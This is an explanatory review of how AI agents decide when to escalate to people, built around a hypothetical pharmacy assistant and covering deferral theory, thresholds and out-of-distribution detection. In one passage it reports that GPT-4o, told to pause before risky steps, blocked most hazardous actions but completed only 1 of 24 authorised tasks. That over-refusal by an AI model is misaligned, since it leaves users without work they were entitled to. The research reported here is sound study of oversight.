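# When AI agents should escalate: recognising situations they cannot frame, and handing them to someone who can

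## What is escalation, and when is a situation one that an agent cannot frame?

Escalation means passing a decision, along with the case it concerns, to a person or system better placed to make it. A call-centre worker escalates a complaint to a supervisor, and a nurse escalates a worsening patient to a doctor. AI agents are programs built on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as sending messages, changing records and making payments. They need to escalate too. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every such action contains an escalation decision, whether or not anyone designed one, because an agent that goes ahead does so without asking a person.

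Most research on escalation concerns agents that may pick the wrong answer from a list that includes the right one. A harder case arises when every answer or action available to the agent is of the wrong kind. A hypothetical pharmacy assistant illustrates the difference.

### A pharmacy assistant with three actions

The assistant handles messages from customers. It can only refill, cancel or explain a prescription. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, gives each action a percentage, and the assistant carries out the action with the highest percentage.

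A customer writes, "Refill the white pill." The customer clearly wants a refill, but their record lists two white tablets, one for blood pressure and one for the thyroid. The assistant estimates a 55% chance that the customer means the blood pressure tablet and a 45% chance that they mean the thyroid tablet.

Another customer writes, "My mother died last night and her morphine is still in the fridge." The classifier returns "cancel" with 94% confidence, and the cancellation would go through without an error message. Somebody should probably cancel the prescription at some point, but doing so would miss nearly everything that matters in the message. A strong opioid would still be in the house, and the customer might not know what to do about it, or about anything else that morning.

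In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) suggest viewing such failures as cases where the model answered a different question from the user's, rather than answering the user's question badly. Their paper is about question-answering models, but the idea fits the pharmacy well. The 94% may be a fair estimate of the chance that the writer wanted a cancellation, given that she wanted one of the three actions, but she had not asked for any of them.

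### Four ways of not knowing

The white pill is a case of low confidence, where an agent is unsure which of several suitable options is correct. One of the two tablets is the right one, and the assistant has some grounds for a guess.

Suppose instead that a customer writes, "Send my refill to my new address," and the record holds only the old one. The assistant has no basis for a guess, but a single question would supply the address. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. Such cases are not sharply separate from low confidence, since a question would settle the case of the white pill too. The missing fact does not always have to come from the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates what only the user can supply,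 such as a preference, from what the agent can look up or compute. It applies this division to records of customer-service agents at work and finds that most of the uncertain moments called for checking something, and only a small portion called for asking the customer.

Lack of permission is a different problem. Suppose a customer going abroad asks for sleeping tablets two weeks early, and only a pharmacist may approve an early refill. The assistant knows what the customer wants and is technically able to provide it, but needs the pharmacist's approval. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this an authority gap. It distinguishes this from a specification gap, where a required detail is missing, and a verification gap, where the agent cannot confirm the current state before its next step. The remedy for a specification gap is to ask for the specific detail; for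 a verification gap, to run one limited check; and for an authority gap, to state the exact action and request approval for it.

The morphine message is a category breakdown, a case in which none of the agent's categories, answers or actions is the right kind for the situation, so none of these remedies works on it. The test is whether one of the agent's actions would be right if it had every missing fact and permission. One would be right for the white pill, the new address and the early refill, but not for the morphine, because knowing the dose, the date of death and the writer's legal standing would not make "refill", "cancel" or "explain" a fitting response. Kirichenko and colleagues draw a comparable line between questions that become answerable once the context gives more detail and questions that have no agreed answer, which stay unanswerable whatever anyone adds.

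Whether a situation is a breakdown depends on the agent. To a pharmacist, the same message is a sad but ordinary part of the job, with known steps for taking back the drug, which is why handing it over is useful. Existing distinctions capture this only in part. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide uncertainty into data uncertainty, where the question has no unique answer because it is ambiguous or incomplete, and model uncertainty, where a unique answer exists but is beyond the particular model. They argue that the first calls for clarification and the second for outside tools. The morphine message fits neither category well, because it is clear but has no single correct answer that a stronger model would work out.

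The kind of uncertainty also affects what the person receiving the case should see. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on AI systems that prescribe drugs, hypothesizes that clinicians will want a summary of competing options when a case is inherently hard, and no recommendation when it is unlike those the system learned from. The worry is that clinicians tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. By that reasoning, a pharmacist who receives the morphine message should not see the recommendation "cancel, 94%" above it.

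### Borderline cases

The oddness of a request is a poor guide to whether an agent can frame it. "I dropped my tablets in the aquarium, can I have them again?" is an unusual message, but if the pharmacy has a rule for lost or damaged medicine, the agent can treat it as a refill request. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *AgentAbstain*, a test of whether agents know when not to act. They count instructions as conflicting only when no possible reading could satisfy them all, and they exclude cases where users knowingly override a default, because declining every unusual request would also be a mistake.

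The opposite case is more dangerous. "Refill my sleeping tablets, I finished the box last night" looks like a routine request. But if the box held a month's supply, the writer may have taken an overdose, and both a refill and a notice that it is too early for one would be the wrong kind of reply.

Some cases depend on whether combinations of the agent's actions count. The assistant has no "pause" action, so a request to pause a prescription until September matches nothing on its list. But it could cancel now and reorder later, if the prescription allows that. Liu and colleagues have a similar rule for broken tools. If forwarding an email fails but reading and resending it would achieve the same result, the agent should do that, and it should stop only when no substitute exists. A missing action is therefore weak evidence of breakdown until the agent has considered combining the actions it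 has.

### What an agent can do instead of acting

Several terms describe the alternatives to going ahead, and everyday speech runs them together.

| Term | Meaning | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Passing a decision, with the case it concerns, to a person or system better placed to make it | The assistant sends the morphine message and the mother's record to the pharmacist on duty, who decides what happens next |
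| Referral | Sending the person being served to another service or professional | It directs the customer who finished the sleeping tablets to an emergency line |
| Deferral | A model leaving one prediction or decision to an expert | It leaves the choice between the two white tablets to a pharmacist |
| Abstention | Declining to answer, whether or not anyone else takes over | It tells the bereaved writer that it cannot answer, and no one else learns of the message |
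| Clarifying question | Asking for a detail the agent needs before it can choose | "Is that the tablet for blood pressure or the one for your thyroid?" |
| Refusal | Declining a request that the agent should not carry out | It will not send one customer's morphine to another |
| Fallback | A safe action instead of the task, such as stopping, undoing changes or handing over | It leaves the mother's prescription untouched and alerts the staff |

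Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as refusal to answer, and then treats it as a spectrum that includes partial answers and expressions of doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues also count caveats and requests for clarification. Liu and colleagues accept a refusal or a clarifying question, but give no credit to an agent that halts silently or voices doubts while still carrying out the action. Under all three definitions, a model can abstain perfectly without any person receiving the case.

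Some designs join the two steps. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent declares that it is abstaining and gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or the limit of its authority. The system then opens an escalation to a suitable person or group. None of these reasons applies to the morphine message, where there is ample evidence and no policy forbids anything.

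Other designs have no handover. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a gate for robots that estimates whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and then executes, asks or refuses. The four probabilities add up to one, so the gate must place even a case that fits none of the categories among them. It would probably classify the morphine message as "infeasible" and refuse it.

### Two errors, and how researchers measure them

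An agent over-escalates when it hands over cases it could have settled, and under-escalates when it keeps cases it should have handed over. In many systems, the agent hands over a decision when its estimated chance of being right falls below a set level, called the escalation threshold. The right threshold depends on how the harm from a mistake compares with the value of a person's time.

Suppose the pharmacy receives 1,000 messages a day and 20 of them need a pharmacist. With the threshold at 60%, the assistant hands over 50 messages, 12 of which need one, so it over-escalates 38 and under-escalates 8. The owner, alarmed by the 8 under-escalations, raises the threshold to 90%. The assistant now hands over 200 messages, including 17 of the 20. Under-escalations fall to 3, one of which is the morphine message, at 94%, and over-escalations rise to 183.

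Precision is the share of handed-over cases that needed a person, which is 24% at the lower threshold and 8.5% at the higher. Recall is the share of cases needing a person that the agent hands over, which is 60% at the lower threshold and 85% at the higher. Precision falls as recall rises because the scores of routine and troublesome messages overlap, so a threshold that catches more troublesome messages also catches more routine ones. AUROC measures this overlap independently of any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case needing a person gets a more worrying score than a randomly chosen case that does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

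A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju connect calibration to the two errors, since an overconfident model acts on predictions it should hand over and an underconfident one escalates decisions it could handle. But good calibration would not solve the problem with the morphine message, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on six of every hundred messages it scores at 94%, and the score does not show which six.

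The trade-off appears in real systems. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for spotting messages outside a chatbot's range. On messages to an online-gaming bot, an earlier method caught 95.0% of the outside messages but sorted only 41.1% of the ordinary ones correctly, while the paper's new method caught 74.8% and sorted 55.7% correctly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found a steeper trade-off when they gave GPT-4o written instructions to pause before risky steps. It blocked 100 of 120 hazardous actions, up from 64, but completed only 1 of 24 properly authorised tasks, down from 19.

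Still, this is only a tendency. Three of the seven models tested improved on both counts with the same instructions, though 24 authorised tasks are too few to show by how much. When a separate program checked each of GPT-4o's tool calls, 90.0% of hazardous actions were blocked and 91.7% of authorised tasks were completed. A better signal can reduce both kinds of error, while moving a threshold reduces one and increases the other.

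### Names for neighbouring problems

"Category breakdown" is not a settled technical term. Most of the available evidence concerns several related problems that researchers have studied under other names.

The broadest case is the unanswerable question. Kirichenko and colleagues collect six types: questions whose answer nobody knows, questions with a false premise, questions whose answer has changed since training, subjective questions, questions that lack a needed detail, and questions whose intent is unclear. They say that the types overlap and do not cover everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that their test scores all six as a single class, "unanswerable", and its own model learns to give the same reply, "I don't know", to all of them. That reply leaves out the type of question, which a person taking over would want to know. Wen and colleagues give a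 reason to treat unanswerable questions separately from low confidence, because whether a question can be answered at all is hard to express as a model's confidence in an answer.

A false premise, an untrue assumption in a question, resembles breakdown. If a customer asks why the pharmacy doubled a dose that never changed, any explanation of the doubling is the wrong kind of answer. But the agent can usually resolve this by correcting the premise, and the morphine message contains nothing to correct.

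In older work on classifiers, a reject option allows a model to make no prediction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of rejection. Ambiguity rejection is for regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, often because the classes overlap. The white pill is a case of this kind. Novelty rejection is for inputs very unlike the training examples, which others call out-of-distribution because they come from a different source or kind than the training data. Novelty overlaps with breakdown but is not the same thing. A refill request in an unfamiliar dialect is novel but fits the list, while the message about the finished box of sleeping tablets does not fit, even though it resembles many earlier refill requests.

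The closest concept is the unseen class, where an input's true class is missing from the classifier's list. In dialogue systems, such an input is called an out-of-scope query. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a test with 150 supported requests and 1,200 queries that match none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". They care more about recall than precision, because a missed query gets a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only prompts the user to try again or explains what the system can do. Such a message is enough for a question about sports teams. In the morphine case, the same message would count as a correct detection even though nobody had taken the case over.

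## When should a system hand over a decision whose possible answers are known?

Theorists have worked out cases like the white pill in detail. One of the two tablets is right, the assistant gives the likelier one a 55% probability, and a pharmacist could settle the question in a minute. Whether asking is worth the minute depends on how much harm a wrong refill would do and how reliable the pharmacist is.

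### The basic threshold

Suppose that a wrong action costs c_w, that a person's time costs c_l, and that the agent's answer is right with probability p. An agent that acts pays nothing when it is right and c_w when it is wrong, which averages out at (1 − p) × c_w. An agent that hands the decision over pays c_l every time. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives

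p < 1 − c_l/c_w

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold gives a lower expected cost than any other if p is perfectly calibrated. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, c_l/c_w is a quarter and the threshold is 75%, so the assistant should ask about the white pill. If a mistake costs only twice as much, the threshold drops to 50% and the assistant should go ahead with the blood pressure tablet.

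They also show that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in p, in either direction. With the threshold at 75%, for example, an agent whose estimates are ten points too high will wrongly keep every case where its true chance of being right is between 65% and 75%. The proof covers tasks with two possible answers and known, fixed costs, and they concede that real costs may be uncertain or depend on the context.

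Someone also has to supply the costs of human review and of mistakes. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on language models that moderate online content, calculates the cost of review as the time reviewers spend multiplied by their hourly pay. The cost of a mistake can't be calculated from hours worked, so the pharmacy's owner would have to decide how many minutes of a pharmacist's day are worth spending to avoid one wrong tablet.

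### When the person can also be wrong

The calculation so far treats the person as infallible. If the person is right only with probability q, handing over costs c_l plus a further (1 − q) × c_w on average, and the comparison becomes

c_l + (1 − q) × c_w < (1 − p) × c_w

which simplifies to

p < q − c_l/c_w

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this rule for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. If q is 95% and a mistake is still four times as bad as asking, the threshold falls from 75% to 70%.

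Suppose the assistant is 72% sure about a message. Measured in units of the pharmacist's time, the expected loss from acting is 0.28 × 4, or 1.12. Asking an infallible pharmacist has a lower expected loss, 1, but asking one who errs on one message in twenty has a higher one, 1.2. If the only person on duty were right 60% of the time, the threshold for acting alone would be 35%, and the assistant should fill the order for the white pill on its own 55% guess.

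### From the reject option to learning to defer

C. K. Chow published the basic rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Dalitz (2009) explains in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* that the system rejects an input when no class reaches a probability of 1 − t, and that the best value of t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. This is the first threshold above in different notation. Chow showed that no other rule rejects fewer inputs for a given error rate.

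The result holds when the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In the pharmacy, that could mean requiring more confidence for a cancellation than for an explanation.

Chow's model doesn't specify who receives the rejected inputs, and it applies the same penalty to each rejection. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) added a decision-maker who receives these inputs, and called the approach learning to defer. During training, they replaced the fixed penalty for passing on an input with the decision-maker's loss on that input. If the decision-maker is equally reliable on every input, the two approaches are equivalent, so the reject option is a special case of learning to defer.

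Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on melanomas without pigment. If the model deferred whenever its own confidence was low, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues extend the argument to fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on patients from that group. They simulated the decision-makers in their experiments because real decision data was hard to obtain.

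### Training the classifier and the rejector together

Most later work builds on the formulation in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), in which a classifier chooses an answer and a rejector decides whether to use that answer or the expert's. When asking the expert carries no penalty, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. This is the rule p < q − c_l/c_w with c_l set to zero. The formulation can also include a penalty for each query.

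Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the classifier jointly with the expert in mind, because a classifier trained alone cannot specialise. The more obvious approach is to train the classifier alone, estimate separately how reliable the expert is on each case, and choose whichever is more likely to be right. In their example, there are two groups of cases, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between the answers. If it is trained alone on all the cases, it will probably draw a line that suits neither group, whereas joint training lets it ignore the expert's group and fit the other one well. In 200 simulated trials of roughly this kind, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the separate approach.

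To train both parts at once, they treat "defer" as one more label. A network that sorts images into ten classes has ten output scores. They add an eleventh for deferral, and the system defers when that score is the highest. Hendrickx and colleagues call this design an integrated rejector. They distinguish it from a dependent rejector, which uses a finished classifier's output, and a separated rejector, which filters inputs before they reach the classifier. A separated rejector can usually catch only novel inputs, because it has no access to the classifier's uncertainty.

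The extra label needs a suitable training objective. The goal is to minimise the number of mistakes the whole system makes, but this count is hard to optimise directly because most small adjustments to a network leave it unchanged. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag propose one that rewards the network for putting weight on the right answer and, on examples the expert got right, for also putting weight on "defer".

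With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the weight on each answer becomes proportional to the chance that it is right, and the weight on "defer" becomes proportional to the chance that the expert is right. For the white pill, with a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, the ratio is 55 to 45 to 95. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 28% for the blood pressure tablet, 23% for the thyroid tablet and 49% for "defer", so the assistant defers.

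A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it perfectly leads to the same decisions as minimising mistakes directly. Mozannar and Sontag prove that theirs is consistent, but *Who Should Predict?* (2023) stresses that the guarantee applies only when training can choose among practically all mathematical functions, which no real network can. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) recounts that earlier consistent losses could fail to find a good pair of linear classifier and deferral rule even when a pair that made no errors existed. Theorists have since found consistent losses that avoid this failure, but their guarantees still apply only to cases drawn from the same source as the training data.

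The method helps in practice, at least on small problems. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the separate approach. In a more realistic test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average human annotator from crowdworkers' labels for the same kind of image. The annotator alone was right on 95.2% of the images, while the combined system was right on 96.3%, with the classifier handling about half of them.

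The scores behind such decisions can still give impossible estimates of the expert's reliability. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tried to estimate that reliability from the "defer" score. In the white pill example, dividing the score of 49% by the remaining 51% correctly gives about 95% for the pharmacist. But nothing in training keeps the "defer" score below one half, and a score of 60% would imply that the pharmacist is right 150% of the time. In their simulation, they got impossible values for 39.4% of the test images. The system may still defer at the right moments, because that depends only on which score is highest, but such a figure can't be used in the threshold formula or shown to a pharmacist. They instead train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another for whether the expert will be right.

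Retraining a large language model to add a "defer" label would be expensive. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) leave the trained model as it is and learn only the deferral rule. They start from a version of Chow's rule that includes the expert and defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. If every mistake counts equally, this is again p < q − c_l/c_w. The rule covers one expert who is always available, and choosing among several experts or rationing their time raises further problems.

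### Deciding partway through a task

An agent working on a long task can hand it over at any point, and evidence about whether it will succeed builds up as it works. Shaikh treats the choice of when to hand over as a problem of when to stop. A junior model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token, it updates its estimated chance of success and either continues or passes the task, with its notes so far, to a senior model. The estimate draws on signals that include how evenly the junior model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A spread-out distribution does not prove that the answer will be wrong, so the link between these signals and success has to be estimated from past attempts that someone has marked right or wrong.

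If the only choice were between handing over now and finishing alone, the junior model should hand over when its chance of success is below q − c_l/c_w plus an allowance for the remaining work. In Shaikh's simulation, the senior model is right 90% of the time. If a mistake counts as 1, the penalty is 0.15 for asking and 0.002 for each of the 40 tokens. The threshold is therefore 75% at the last token and nearly 83% at the first. Since the junior model starts with a 60% chance of success, under this rule it hands over 62% of tasks after one token.

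The simpler rule hands over too early because it doesn't account for the fact that generating one more token takes little compute and could show whether the attempt is going well. A better schedule starts at the last token, where waiting can bring no more evidence, and works backwards, calculating at each point whether another token is worth the compute. The resulting threshold stays between 2% and 8% for most of the task and jumps to 75% at the end. This schedule hands over 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the simpler rule, and gets more of them right (96.0% against 93.4%) while using less compute. Both accuracy figures exceed the senior model's own 90%, but Shaikh discounts this as an artefact because the simulated senior model is as reliable on hard tasks as on easy ones.

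Real models behave less neatly. Shaikh also ran a small and a larger version of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder on 257 programming tasks. The small one solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. Neither solved 43 of the tasks, so no rule for handing over could have helped with those. With a single fixed threshold, the pair solved 74.7% of the tasks while generating slightly fewer tokens than the small model would have alone. Letting the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over took about 40% more tokens for the same accuracy. These token counts ignore the larger model's greater compute per token, so they understate the resources used by any system that escalates. The experiment covered one pair of models and one set of tasks, and it did not test the backward-computed schedule.

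Better schedules cannot correct for an agent that is confidently wrong. When Shaikh altered the simulation so that 30% of the failing attempts gave off the signals of success, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, just when the junior model needed more help. The formula also counts only the computation used by the steps taken, not the work of reversing them, which matters for an agent that uses tools. A half-written program is easy to abandon, but an agent that has already cancelled a prescription may leave the pharmacist with something to undo.

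### A test on photographs of the eye

In learning to defer, a model learns from data which cases to hand over, so it may choose badly when the data changes. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, suspected that general measures of uncertainty would cope better, because they do not depend on having learned which training cases to defer. They tested this on glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye.

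The data came from AIROGS, a public collection of 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which show glaucoma. The researchers used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and built every method on the same type of image network. For each method, they measured how accuracy on the remaining images changed as the system deferred more of them. If a system defers the images it would have got wrong, accuracy on the rest should rise. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on diseased eyes and on healthy eyes, because a model that called every eye healthy would score about 97% on ordinary accuracy.

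Two of the seven methods learned to defer. The one-stage method trains a single network with an added "defer" label. The two-stage method first trains several networks, then trains a small additional network that reads their outputs and either diagnoses or defers. The other five methods defer when a measure of uncertainty crosses a threshold:

- The softmax method takes one network's output and measures how close it is to 50%.
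- An ensemble trains ten networks from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network ten times, randomly switching off part of it on each run.
- SWAG tracks how a network's internal weights vary during training and samples ten versions of the network from that variation.
- A Bayesian neural network learns a range for each weight instead of a single value, and also yields ten samples.

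On ordinary test images, both learned methods did well when they deferred few images, but accuracy on the remaining images started to fall once one method deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. Small changes in the penalty for deferring greatly changed how often the models deferred, which would make them hard to set up in a clinic.

The two-stage method had also learned a shortcut. It mostly deferred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have diagnosed them correctly. The shortcut may have arisen because, without deferral, the method classified 98% of healthy eyes correctly but only 44% of diseased ones, so disease was a fair predictor of error. The system was supposed to pick out its own likely errors, so this was a failure, even though sending every suspected case to a doctor may sound prudent.

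Softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network became more accurate as they deferred more, as intended. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy fell as deferrals increased, across all deferral rates. The uncertainty methods were also hard to set up. Most of their estimates were close to zero, and a slight change in the threshold sometimes made a system defer everything. For the Bayesian network, the useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

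Wundram and Baumgartner then added five levels of blur and five levels of random noise to the test images. Blur had little effect. Under noise, the two-stage method consistently deferred images it had classified correctly and kept those it had misclassified, while the one-stage method sometimes deferred less when the penalty for deferring was lowered. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as intended.

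This is decent evidence that learned deferral can be brittle, but it comes from one dataset and two learned methods, and the corruption was artificial. Photographs from a different camera were meant to provide a natural shift, but none of the models could diagnose them acceptably, so there was no point in measuring deferral. Neither training loss included doctors' answers; both gave deferral a fixed penalty, as in Chow's model. The study therefore does not test the main attraction of learning to defer, which is adapting to what a particular expert does well.

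The evidence for uncertainty measures is weaker in other settings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images, under corruptions such as cloud and motion blur. On clean images, confidence tracked correctness. As the corruption worsened, the benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of images shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models, setting them aside made results worse. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), on systems that learn by imitation, explains that this problem has no general solution because a guarantee that holds under any change in the data must either assume something about its structure or let the system decline some inputs. In all these experiments the categories still apply, since even a noisy photograph shows an eye with or without glaucoma.

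### What the theory takes for granted

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) sets out the standard model, which assumes a fixed list of labels that includes both the true answer and the expert's answer, and an expert whose abilities never change. These simplifications are reasonable for the white pill. The fixed list is a problem for the message about the dead mother's morphine, and it limits the pharmacist as much as the assistant. A pharmacist might arrange to collect the drug and ask how the customer is coping, but that response would have to be labelled "refill", "cancel" or "explain", or left out of the training record.

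The "defer" label does not reliably provide for such messages. Dalitz explains that one cannot simply add a class called "unknown", because nobody can estimate from the training data what unknown inputs look like. The "defer" label avoids this problem only because it stands for cases that the expert got right, which the data does contain. A network trained this way learns to defer on the sorts of message that pharmacists have handled well before. If none of those messages reported a death, its "defer" score for this one is an extrapolation.

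Collecting past expert decisions is a burden even in ordinary cases, because Mozannar and Sontag's method requires an expert's answer to every training example. When they had answers for only some of the images, they trained a second model to predict where the expert would err and used its predictions to fill in the rest. That works when the missing cases resemble the recorded ones. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people. A pharmacy chain would then have more bereavement messages to learn from than a single shop, provided somebody had recorded what the pharmacists did.

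The formula can also be given the wrong p. For the morphine message, the true value of p is about zero, which would trigger a handover at any sensible threshold, but the formula uses the classifier's 94%. With that value and an infallible pharmacist, the assistant would hand the message over only if the owner rated a mistake as about 17 times as bad as asking. With a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, the owner would have to rate a mistake as 100 times as bad, and the assistant would then also hand over every routine refill on which it was less than 94% sure.

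## Why can a model be confident about a case that fits none of its categories?

The pharmacy's classifier gave "cancel" 94% for the message about the dead mother's morphine, and there was no mistake in its arithmetic. The high figure follows from how such a model calculates confidence:

1. The model divides its probability among a fixed list of options, and the shares must add up to one.
2. Each share is therefore the chance that an option is right, given that something on the list is right.
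3. Evidence changes the shares only by fitting one option better than another.
4. Evidence that fits every option badly can still fit one of them much less badly than the rest.

So a high share is compatible with there being no suitable option at all. Suppose that a certain message would turn up once in a billion times if option A were right and once in a trillion times if option B were right. These figures are likelihoods, meaning the probability of the evidence given each option. If A and B start out equally probable, the probability of A after the message arrives is

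(1/billion) ÷ (1/billion + 1/trillion) = 99.9%

The answer would be the same whether the likelihoods were near one in ten or near one in ten thousand, as long as the ratio between them was the same, because the division removes any sign that neither option could plausibly have produced the message.

Neural networks do something similar with scores. A network that classifies messages usually gives each option a raw score, then applies softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. Scores of 2 for "cancel", −1 for "explain" and −2 for "refill" give "cancel" 94%. Subtracting ten from every score still gives 94%. The reverse happened with the white pill, where the assistant was only 55% confident although both tablets were the right kind of answer.

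### What detectors measure

Most detectors for inputs outside a model's training distribution use the confidence or internal workings of a classifier trained only on ordinary inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that such a classifier often lacks the information the detector needs. Its example is a classifier trained on cats and dogs and then shown an airplane. Training rewarded the classifier only for learning features that separate cats from dogs. If it treats pointed ears as evidence of a cat, it might treat a tail fin the same way and confidently label the airplane a cat.

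The same thing happened when a small network trained to tell cars from trucks was shown dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

Detectors that rely on uncertainty measure doubt about which label is right, so they can flag a familiar case that is ambiguous and miss an unfamiliar one that the model labels confidently. Li and colleagues tested such detectors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Some of the photographs show objects from several classes, so a network is unsure how to label them even though they come from its training distribution. The detectors could barely tell these from photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

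They also tested 14 networks on three collections of outside images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, a detector based on the highest probability accepted 66.5% of the outside images on average. Detectors based on the raw scores before softmax, which avoid the cancellation described above, still accepted more than 60%.

Other detectors use a network's features, the numbers it uses to represent an image internally, and flag an image whose features lie far from those of the training images. But training does not push a network to develop features that its task does not require. When Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A standard distance measure separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. Similarly, training does little to make a pharmacy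 classifier distinguish a death from a change of doctor if both usually end in a cancellation.

Even when the features differ, the detector has to weight the right ones. Keeping only the most useful features improved the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but picking them required access to the outside images. The features that worked best for one outside collection made detection worse on others.

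Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. The one language test used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of ordinary pairs. At the same 95% threshold, the detectors accepted 95% to 96% of pairs taken from image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. The caption result is weak evidence about cases that fit none of a model's categories, because BART's labels still apply to captions, which can follow from or contradict each other. The Wikipedia result is more relevant, since a question is not a statement that another sentence could contradict.

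### Why the usual remedies fall short

Larger models help. On the hardest outside collection, the share of outside images accepted fell from 83% for a small network to 56% for the largest one, which had been trained on images from across the internet. To estimate the best any feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both ordinary and outside images, although a real detector would not have the outside images to train on. Even with the largest network, this classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score, and the practical detectors did worse.

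Training on more varied data also helps models detect cases that fit none of their categories, partly because it leaves fewer cases unlike anything in the training data. In a comparison of 54 networks, detection was much better in those whose earlier training had included a larger image collection, although their accuracy on ordinary images was hardly different. The test images that fit none of the categories came from that same larger collection.

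Ensembles are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs by how much several networks disagree about them. That disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so networks trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs could agree about everything, including the airplane. Li and colleagues tested a related Bayesian method on a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that it became worse at detecting images outside those categories as the training set grew. They did not run this test on ensembles, so the conclusion about ensembles rests on the argument about training data. Two similar measures did well in the glaucoma study, which does not contradict this argument because the categories there still applied.

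The most direct remedy is to add an "unseen" class and train it on examples that fit none of the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it knew. If a pharmacy trained its model's "other" class on questions about parking and opening hours, the model would probably catch a question about the car park's height limit. But it could still miss the morphine message, which shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary cancellations.

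A variant called outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly across the existing classes when given an outside example, without adding a new class. This improved detection on most of the outside collections, but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the ordinary classes, which a useful system should still recognise.

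Another approach is to have a model learn how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones, but ordinary inputs can be improbable too. The exact wording of almost any long message is extremely improbable, even if it only asks for a refill. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks the frequency of each breed would rate a typical dog as 100 times less probable than a typical cat, although both belong in the collection. The relevant comparison is between how probable an input is among ordinary inputs and how probable it would be among inputs from outside that group. Calculating it requires a description of those outside inputs.

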